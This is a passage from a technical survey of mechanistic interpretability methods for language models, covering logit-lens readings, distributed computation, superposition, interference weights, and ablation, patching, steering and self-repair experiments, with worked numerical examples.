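Removing one of the 100 components lowers the right token only from 10 to 9.95 standard deviations. Testing the components by removing them one at a time would therefore make each seem unimportant, even though together they produce the whole answer.

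All of this depends on the noise being independent across components. If the noise in each pair of components has a correlation of ρ, the height of the right token after adding n components is

n / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 100 components and a correlation of 0.01, the height is 7.1 and the right token still comes first. With a correlation of 0.1, the height is 3.0 and about 120 tokens rank higher. Adding components beyond 100 then barely helps, because the shared part of the noise grows as fast as the signal. This limits the height to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or 3.2 in this case. When correlations are negative, components cancel each other's noise, so the right token stands out with fewer components.

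Real components probably share noise. Many of them raise the logits of frequent tokens, and the logits of tokens with similar unembedding columns rise and fall together. Training can also make components cancel each other's errors. These two effects may not balance, so the square-root rule is a starting point that needs checking on each model.

Choosing components by their scores can also produce this pattern by accident. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons whose scores are pure noise, and we pick the 100 that score highest for "Tuesday". Each raises "Tuesday" by about 2.7 standard deviations on average, so their sum puts it nearly 27 standard deviations above the average token. The same procedure would put any other token first. To show that weak contributions add up to an answer, we have to sum a whole block, or choose the components on one set of prompts and sum their scores on another.

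In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". They applied the logit lens separately to the three paths that reach the output. The highest-scoring token was " Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" was the only token that scored fairly highly on all three paths, and it had the highest total when the three scores were added.

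Three contributions are too few for noise to average out as it does with 100, so "E" had to score fairly high on every path. Labelling each path by its top token would have given three wrong answers without explaining how the paths together produced "E".

### How models recall facts

Most research on distributed computation in language models concerns facts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as the one about the Colosseum and found several mechanisms whose outputs add together. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of many attributes associated with it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Others attend to the relation, here "country", and raise the logits of many countries. "Mixed" heads do both, and MLP blocks also raise the logits of tokens that fit the relation.

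Two groups of heads can together single out an answer that neither singles out alone. In an example with invented numbers, the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "gladiator", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "France" and "Spain". The answer, "Italy", then gets 4, and every other token gets 2 or less. Each group's list of tokens makes sense when read through the logit lens, but a reader who checks only whether "Italy" ranks first might dismiss both groups.

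To analyze the mixed heads, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's direct logit attribution by source token, like the split by position in *Logit Prisms*. This separated a mixed head's attribution into one contribution from the subject and another from the relation. Counting components can therefore understate the number of contributions, since one head may make two.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) had less success explaining how a model looks up a fact in the first place. They studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the right sport. They narrowed the lookup to five early MLP blocks, which together have about 50,000 neurons, and tried to work out what individual neurons contribute, but did not arrive at a readable account. A simple linear classifier could recover the sport from the residual stream after these blocks, but no small set of neurons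 explained how it got there.

The computation may be spread over many neurons partly because of the task. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help with the next athlete, so the model has no general rule to apply and no obvious intermediate steps. It has to memorise each pairing, and it can divide that work among neurons in any way that gives the right total. This is consistent with each neuron contributing weakly but doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed readable neurons by using the wrong method.

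The plain logit lens would have helped little in this search, because the lookup happens at the position of the athlete's name, where neurons have no direct effect on the answer.

In a November 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread out, in that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They concluded that a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths and that facts, "although distributed, are still readable".

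Their reply shows that some contributions that looked weak may be readable. The difference may come partly from examining what the neurons output rather than what activates them, since a neuron that activates on a puzzling mixture of names could still have an output clearly related to basketball.

The finding doesn't show how the early blocks perform the lookup, for example how the input weights of a neuron that writes "basketball" pick out the right athletes from thousands of names. Relatedness is also a looser standard than correctness, since basketball, Chicago and championships are all connected to Michael Jordan. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often neurons with no role in a fact would also seem related to it.

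### Many heads with small effects

The same pattern of many small effects occurs when models answer questions about images. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten such models to name the main object in a picture. One of them was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. On 200 photographs that the model identified correctly, they blocked the flow of information from the image through one head at a time by replacing the head's keys and values for the image with averages.

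In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the resulting difference in the answer's logit. This may be partly because other heads compensated for the missing one, but many small, additive contributions would produce the same result without compensation.

To measure the heads together, Kim and colleagues blocked many random subsets and fitted a linear model to the results:

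predicted logit = b + Σ θᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and the fitted number θᵢ is head i's contribution. The logit is rescaled to be 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when none are.

The fit was good in all ten models, explaining more than 77% of the variation on average, with a correlation above 0.88 between predicted and actual logits. To a fair approximation, the heads' effects therefore add up. Ranking heads by θ also gave smaller sets of sufficient heads than ranking them by their individual effects or by how much attention they paid to the image, so heads that attend strongly to the image do not necessarily contribute much to the answer.

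Kim and colleagues found that they had to block many more heads to suppress a model's answer than they had to restore to recover it. They first blocked all heads and restored the most important ones until the answer's logit reached 80% of its normal value. They then started with the intact model and blocked heads until the logit fell below 20%. The gap between the two counts was wider in larger models. The models evidently have more heads that can help produce the answer than they need.

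These tests measure the size of each head's effect but don't show which tokens its output promotes. Finding that out requires projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary. For a head responsible for 3% of the "dog" logit, "dog" may rank first in the resulting list or thousands of places down. If "dog" ranks first for most of the heads, their contributions are readable, even if each one is small.

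### Arithmetic with waves

Arithmetic shows that a contribution can look meaningless in a list of top tokens and still follow a simple rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a helix, a straight line combined with several circles:

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …) with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

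A circle with T = 10 returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. On the circle for the last digit, 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same direction as 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

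Suppose the right answer is 47, and four components each score the number tokens with a wave of one period that peaks at 47. (The numbers are invented.)

| Token | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 49 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 48 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

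The component with a period of 10 gives equal scores to 7, 17, 27 and so on. Tiny irregularities would determine the order of these numbers in a list of its top tokens, and other tokens might be mixed in. The component with a period of 100 gives 46, 47 and 48 almost the same score. Only the sum of the components ranks 47 first, and its lead over 37 is small.

Unlike the noise in the earlier example, these unwanted scores form waves, which we can see by plotting a component's scores for all the numbers in numerical order instead of sorting them by score. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks and to the inputs of single neurons, and supported their account by intervening on the models. The neuron in *Logit Prisms* that separated odd digits from even ones would be the simplest case, a wave with a period of 2.

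Arithmetic components are therefore an intermediate case between readable components and weak ones. A component's top tokens don't reveal the answer, but someone who knows how to order the tokens can interpret its full set of scores. Similar patterns may exist in other domains with a natural order, such as dates or musical notes, but for most of the vocabulary nobody knows a suitable order in advance.

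### Components with several jobs

A component can also be hard to label because it does different things in different texts. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the attention heads in each layer and inspected which of the learned features each head helped to produce. They studied all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

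The estimate depends on human judgements about which roles are related, and it counts all roles equally. A head can have a dozen minor roles even though most of its effect comes from one, as head 10.7's does from copy suppression. But the estimate is a good reason to distrust a label such as "the country head" when all the prompts used to assign it were about countries.

The usual explanation for components with several functions is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, in which a neuron or head responds to several unrelated concepts. Polysemanticity can occur even when the model has plenty of room for all of those concepts.

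If feature A gives two neurons activations of (1, 1) and feature B gives them (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features and looks mixed on its own. The two directions are perpendicular, though, so a rotation separates the features perfectly. The features are in superposition only once a third is added to the same two neurons. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so at least two of them overlap, and activating one partly activates the other.

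In a component reading, the right change of coordinates can exactly recover features that merely lie at an angle to the neurons, but not features in superposition, because those partly overlap even when each one is described perfectly.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that learned features correspond poorly to individual neurons. For 82% of the features that a sparse autoencoder found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. When the researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

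This comparison concerns what activates a neuron, whereas researchers who have defended neurons more recently find more order in what a neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap found a low rate of mixed outputs, and Tigges and colleagues found mostly single roles. Both findings count against the claim that neurons have several jobs. ROTATE takes the opposite approach and splits a neuron's weights into separate parts. A poor match between neurons and autoencoder features counts against neurons only if the features are the better units, and the correlation cannot show that.

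Readable and unreadable neurons may coexist. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last MLP block of GPT-2, describes 27 neurons as individually interpretable. It attributes this to their function, which is to route the computation rather than to supply knowledge. It classes about 3,040 other neurons as "entangled" and, according to the study, knowledge is distributed across this group. It expects sparse autoencoders to be most useful there.

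If that division is right, a short list of readable neurons could badly misrepresent the block, because the neurons that are easy to name have a different function from the rest. However, researchers call neurons "entangled" partly because they could not interpret them, and some may become readable with a better method, as in the studies of facts.

### How few neurons are enough

Counting the neurons a behaviour requires is another way to challenge the view that computation is widely distributed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* counted them for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Given "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers like", the model must prefer the verb form that matches the subject. The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the singular and plural forms.

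They selected neurons in three steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and on a version with the number of the subject changed, and record how much each neuron's activation changes.
2. Multiply this change by the gradient of the logit difference, computed with the normalisation scales, the gates and the attention weights held fixed.
3. Average the result over 300 pairs of sentences, and keep the neurons with the highest values.

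A circuit C then has to pass two tests on 40 new pairs. The first replaces every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and measures how much of the behaviour is left:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. The second test, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the neurons inside the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

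The number of components in a circuit depends heavily on the unit being counted. When the researchers used the entries of each MLP block's output vector instead of neuron activations, the circuits were about 100 times larger. A single neuron's output vector in this model has 4,096 entries, which are meaningless individually because what matters is the vector's direction. Counting entries therefore splits one neuron's contribution into thousands of parts, so some of the evidence that computation is widely distributed may come from the choice of unit.

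The result is evidence that agreement, at least, does not depend on very many weak contributions. It is less informative about whether the neurons are readable, because they were chosen for their effect, not their token lists. That effect includes influence through later components, so some of the 100 may have uninformative token lists. A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a readable account. On questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded particular steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

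Choosing between two verb forms is also easier than picking the right token from the whole vocabulary. In the invented example with 100 components, the right token had to score higher than 99,999 others. Eight components are enough to put it above one specific alternative about 98% of the time, but the same eight would rank it only around 230th in the whole vocabulary. So a small circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" doesn't imply that few neurons determine the complete prediction.

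The much larger counts that inneratom-ai found on ordinary text are compatible with the agreement circuit, which only has to preserve one grammatical contrast. Keeping a model's loss nearly unchanged requires preserving almost everything it predicts, from spelling to topic.

### Strong links that the model never uses

Superposition affects weights as well as activations. In the small model of Turner and colleagues, each input token has 4,096 direct connections to the output, one for each token in the vocabulary. They call these connections virtual weights because the model doesn't store them. A token's virtual weights are the product of its embedding, which has only 256 entries, and W_U. Training cannot set 4,096 weights independently by adjusting 256 numbers. It can set the ones that matter for prediction roughly right, but the others take whatever values result from the multiplication.

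Some interference weights end up large. Turner and colleagues use this term for connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. For example, the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. If training could have adjusted this weight alone, there would have been no reason to make it large. An arithmetically correct reading of the weights from "IN" would therefore put "utions" first.

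The problem was already known from an artificial setting. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) described it as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights, rather than explaining its behaviour one prompt at a time. Anthropic's researchers had also noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens.

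In the small model, Turner and colleagues could measure what each connection does. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. A second measure, effectiveness, estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a connection of strength w to a token's logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

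where s is the activation of the source (1 when the input token is present and 0 otherwise) and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a connection with a large weight can have almost no effect on the output. Suppose one connection has a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another has a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30%. If both sources are active, the effectiveness is 0.0000045 for the first and 0.026 for the second, so the connection with the smaller weight changes the output almost 6,000 times as much. Even multiplying the first token's odds by twenty would leave its probability close to zero.

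For "IN", the connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from that token. Sorting by effectiveness removed it from the top of the list and put "T" first and "E" second. The leading tokens were all upper-case continuations, as expected for a fragment that tends to appear in upper-case text.

Large weights are sometimes informative. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP block's neurons with learned features that tend to have a single meaning. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to a full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These connections are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. A reader can't tell from these tokens alone which feature's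 weights are reliable, though a reader who knows what activates the second feature would have reason to be suspicious.

The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle of the range helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The same formula could still improve readings in larger models. For a neuron in the last MLP block, w would be the neuron's score for a token and s its activation divided by the frozen scale. This would weight each token by how plausible it is when the neuron is active, but it would require running the model on a large amount of text.

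Connections inside the model can also be misleading when their effects cancel. One feature in the small model activates on newlines in computer code. It relies on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other kinds of white space keep it from activating on them. Its largest positive weights come from position embeddings, which alone would suggest that it detects certain places in a text. But position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two together amount to a roughly constant bias.

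Removing the interference still leaves a large network. Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, which raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38. About 99 million weights remained, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average. An estimated 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% took 13.6%. They suspect that better ways of ranking weights won't reduce these numbers much, and that a sparser description would need units other than tokens and learned features.

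## Testing a reading by ablation and patching

A component can have a large score and still make little difference to the model's behaviour, as with the strong connection from "IN" to "utions". To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its output and measure how the prediction changes. This test can disagree with a reading of the component even when both are correct, because they measure different effects.

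### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three effects of replacing a component's output c with another vector c′:

- The direct effect is the change in a logit when every other component keeps its original output.
- The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps c, but the later components take the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

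With the final scale frozen, the direct effect is the score of c′ minus the score of c. If c′ is zero, the direct effect is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed. In the first invented example, deleting the head had a direct effect of −6 on the logit for "Paris", an indirect effect of +3 and a total effect of −3.

| Test | What happens to the component's output | Effect measured |
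|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros replace it | Total |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many texts replaces it | Total |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a randomly chosen text replaces it | Total |
| Activation patching | Its output on a matched text replaces it | Total |
| Path patching | The replacement acts only along a chosen path | Direct if the path leads straight to the logits, otherwise part of the indirect effect |
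| Steering | The researcher adds or removes the vector that was read | Total |

### Ablation

The three kinds of ablation follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record a logit or logit difference.
2. Run it again, substituting the replacement for the component's output.
3. Let every later layer recompute, and subtract the first result from the second.

A vector of zeros may be far from the component's usual output, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Zeros can also reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the highest direct effect. The final normalisation scale shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. A smaller scale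 enlarges all the remaining logits, which hides part of the ablation's effect.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the component writes on every text and removes only what varies. But the average may be a vector the component never produces. Resample ablation uses a real output but brings in information from an unrelated text. McGrath and colleagues found that results varied widely between replacements, so they averaged over 15 for each prompt.

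Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They start from two matched texts, such as a true statement and a false one, on which a neuron has activations a and a′. The dose of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the other text's activation −1. Suppose that a is 4 and a′ is −2. Zero ablation then has a dose of −1/3, so it introduces a weak version of the opposite signal. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 3, mean ablation has a dose of 2/3 and leaves most of the original signal in place. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore differ greatly in strength.

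### Patching

Activation patching follows the same steps as resample ablation, except that the second text differs from the first in one chosen respect, such as which name occurs twice. The close match keeps the replacement realistic, but a component that handles something the two texts share will seem unimportant, because its output is nearly the same for both. When the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the original information or the addition of the new information.

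The same operation can test a complete explanation of a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from texts that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should still show the behaviour.

Path patching limits where the change can spread. To test the route from one head to a later one, a researcher replaces the earlier head's output with its value from another run, but only in the later head's input, and keeps the components in between at their original values. If the route leads straight to the logits, the result equals the difference between the head's direct logit attributions in the two runs, apart from any change in the normalisation scale. The main artefact is that patching mixes vectors from two runs in a way no single text would produce.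 The result also depends on which components are held fixed, and the indirect-object study did not hold later MLP blocks fixed.

### Steering along the vector that was read

If a reading suggests that a vector stands for "Tokyo", adding more of that vector should make the model act accordingly. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested two such edits on Gemma-3-4B. A push adds a word's direction d to the residual stream h at the last position:

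h′ = h + α‖h‖d

A swap removes the old word's direction and adds the new word's, in proportion to how much of the old one was there:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

In both formulas, d has length 1, and α and s set the strength of the edit.

When Zahedi and colleagues added a vector in the direction of a word's column of W_U, that word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards. This is little evidence of what the model was computing, because the residual connections carry the added vector to the end, where it raises the word's logit whether or not any component writes that vector. Random vectors of the same size succeeded in at most 4% of cases, which rules out general disruption as the explanation but not the added vector's direct effect on the logit.

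The swap is more informative because it changes an input to the computation and checks for a different word in the answer. Replacing "France" with "Japan" at the country's position should change the answer to "Tokyo". At layer 20, such swaps worked for 73% of country pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with directions from W_U. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the direction was wrong for that layer.

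Zahedi and colleagues also found a readable word that the model did not use. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last position. Swapping the state at the city's position made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last position worked in at most 8%. On the Dallas prompt, swapping "Texas" for "California" there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

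### Self-repair

A further complication is that ablating a block can do less damage than its direct effect predicts. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP block, they compared the direct effect on the top token's logit with the total effect of resample ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a block can also disrupt later ones, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

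Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention block in layer 20 contributed substantially more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early blocks showed the opposite disagreement, with large total effects but almost no direct effect.

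Ablating a block can also have a small total effect because later components erase its contribution, as happens with head L0H2 in GELU-4L. In that case, little of the contribution reaches the model's output even without the ablation. If a later component compensates only after the ablation, the block's contribution does reach the output of the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, including 1 million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

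self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair occurred in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

Part of this repair needs no response from any component. If only the normalisation scale reacts, changing from S to S′, then

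change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where each head contributed most, the change in scale offset around 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, and raising negative shares to zero can inflate the average.

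The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP neurons. A few neurons often account for much of it. For head L30H8 in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda gave no overall figure for the neurons' share, because small changes in the set-up could alter it.

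*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides the repair exactly by source for one task, indirect-object sentences. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which had less to suppress, 0.51 came from the net response of all other components, and the rest came from normalisation.

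They then compared models from the Pythia family after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M made up for the whole loss, but in Pythia-12B a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. So heads with the same direct contribution can have very different ablation effects in different models.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair is not a reaction to damage at all. In four models, they varied the dose in one or two neurons that carry much of a true-or-false verdict and measured how later components' contributions changed. Of 81 later directions, 68 followed a straight line:

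contribution = baseline + γλ

For 52 of them γ was negative, so they worked against the neurons' signal even in the intact model. Ablation merely removes this opposition. The count does not show how common such directions are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose token lists contained words for truth or falsity.

In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later components' response. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which is a share of the head's direct effect. Patching one or two neurons with their values from a matched text also probably changes the length of the residual stream vector much less than replacing a whole head's output.

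Components often counteract each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between adjacent layers. GPT-2, the source of much of the early evidence for component readings, is one of the two exceptions.

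A small ablation effect therefore does not refute a large reading, because the effect includes changes in other components, which the reading leaves out. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation scale, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation. Ablating several components at once also helps when they can compensate for one another, as with the LLaVA heads. Repair is usually incomplete, so ablating single components still finds many of the important ones.

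### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) compares readings, ablation and steering on a single token. It studies solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the calculation correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to give 323 instead of 83 for a determinant. The study covers Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4 on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts.

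Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus that of the other sign. They used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test and kept 2,253 new cases for the causal tests. With the logit lens, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. Direct logit attribution traced the lead to a few late MLP blocks. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards minus regardless of which sign the model was writing. In Llama, layer 79 boosted whichever sign the model was writing.

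They then ablated single heads, single MLP blocks and whole sets of MLP blocks. For the MLP blocks, they removed only the part of the output along the "sign direction", which is the W_U column for "-" with the column for "+" subtracted, adjusted for the final normalisation. The table gives the average change in the wrong sign's lead on new determinant errors.

| Model | Most effective head | Most effective MLP block | Selected MLP blocks together | Random sets of MLP blocks |
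|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |

Qwen's head 44 in layer 77 had the highest direct score of the candidate heads, 0.36. But ablating it reduced an average lead of 5.19 by only 0.17, less than 7% of the effect of removing the selected MLP parts together. It did not change the sign of the lead in any of the 147 cases, and neither did removing every head in that layer. Removing the selected MLP parts together changed the sign in 24 cases, compared with about 2 for random sets.

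The comparison is uneven because it sets one head against several whole blocks. The sign direction comes from W_U, so removing that direction also deletes the blocks' direct contribution to the lead, and some of the drop follows from arithmetic alone. The random sets are a useful control, but they include blocks that never contributed much along that direction.

In Gemma, direct scores instead missed late heads that affected the output. These heads scored close to zero, yet on integration by parts, ablating one head in layer 60 lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 and ablating another raised it by 0.51. Removing all the heads that supported the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80 and changed 5 of 73 signs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLP blocks. Gemma 3 also normalises each attention block's output before adding it to the stream, so direct scores calculated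 without this step could be too small.

In Phi, head 33 in layer 36 had a direct score of 2.89 on determinants, higher than any MLP block's. Ablating this head lowered the lead by 0.46 in one run and had no effect in a repeat. Phi's selected MLP blocks did no better than random ones.

For the steering test, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted three times the component along the sign direction d at two late layers:

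h′ = h − 3(h · d) d

This flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's new integration cases but only about 4% of Phi's on either task, even though Phi's decisions were among the most consistently late, at 97% and 100% of errors. Random directions flipped 1 of 923 signs across all the models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that finding where a model writes a decision does not mean the decision can be steered there.

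The edit also didn't distinguish mistakes from correct answers. In Llama's answers to determinant problems, the edit broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs but none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction evidently represents "minus" rather than "error".

Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi's resistance to large leads (a median of 17.8 logits on determinants) and to a decision spread over about 15 layers. They also propose that blocks that push a fixed sign are easier to steer than blocks that boost the current sign, but their results don't fit this well. Llama has the clearest boosting block and Qwen the clearest fixed-sign blocks, yet the edit flipped more of Llama's wrong minus signs than Qwen's on both tasks (35% against 28%, and 81% against 37%).

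### Negation

Ablation can also help decide which outputs are worth reading. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues examined prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could answer by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words like "mammal", or by promoting animals in general and suppressing amphibians.

To find the attention blocks involved in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues used two tests at the last position:

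1. In attention-sink ablation, they allowed the heads in a few neighbouring layers to attend only to the first token and the current one. This stops the heads from bringing in information from anywhere else.
2. In a modified form of path patching, they replaced the attention outputs in those layers with outputs from the same prompt without "not".

Both tests held the attention patterns in all other layers fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute, so the measured effect also includes indirect effects through those blocks. The ablation uses nothing from another prompt, which avoids one ambiguity of patching. Both tests singled out middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama.

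Zhou and colleagues then projected the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had a language model label the ten highest-scoring tokens in each layer. For over 80% of prompts, at least one layer promoted a token related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For over 30%, at least one layer suppressed a token related to the original concept, such as "European" when the prompt excluded Europe. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression but rely more on construction.

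The 80% figure depends on a loose criterion, since one match among about 90 tokens is enough. Promotion is also easier to detect than suppression, because there are usually more words for places outside Asia than for Asia. The peak at layer 14 is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason for chance matches to cluster where the ablation does the most damage.

Later attention blocks worked against the correct answer. Llama preferred the right word on only 50.5% of negated prompts, and applying the attention-sink ablation from a later layer onwards raised this to 67.8%. In Mistral, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. A search only for ablations that harm performance would have missed these blocks.

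### Combining a reading with a total effect

A reading is clear if its tokens form a more coherent pattern than those of a suitable baseline. A total effect is large if it clearly exceeds the effect of ablating random components. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing sets of the same size.

| | Large total effect | Small total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading | The component matters, possibly through the tokens it writes | The component writes these tokens, but its importance is unknown |
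| Unclear reading | The component matters, probably through a route the reading misses | Neither test gives evidence of a role on these texts |

Even when the reading is clear and the effect is large, the effect has to match the reading. A head could write "Paris" and also redirect a later head, and losing the second function might cause most of the damage when we remove the head. The Sudoku heads passed a stricter test, because ablating them raised the logits of illegal placements only in the regions they covered. Barez and colleagues measure this specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of controls.

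A component can have a clear reading but a small effect, as Phi's head 33 does. This may be due to self-repair, redundancy or later components that routinely cancel its output. We can hold later components fixed to check whether the direct contribution is real, and ablate likely substitutes together to check for redundancy. We can say what the component writes, but we cannot yet call it essential or irrelevant.

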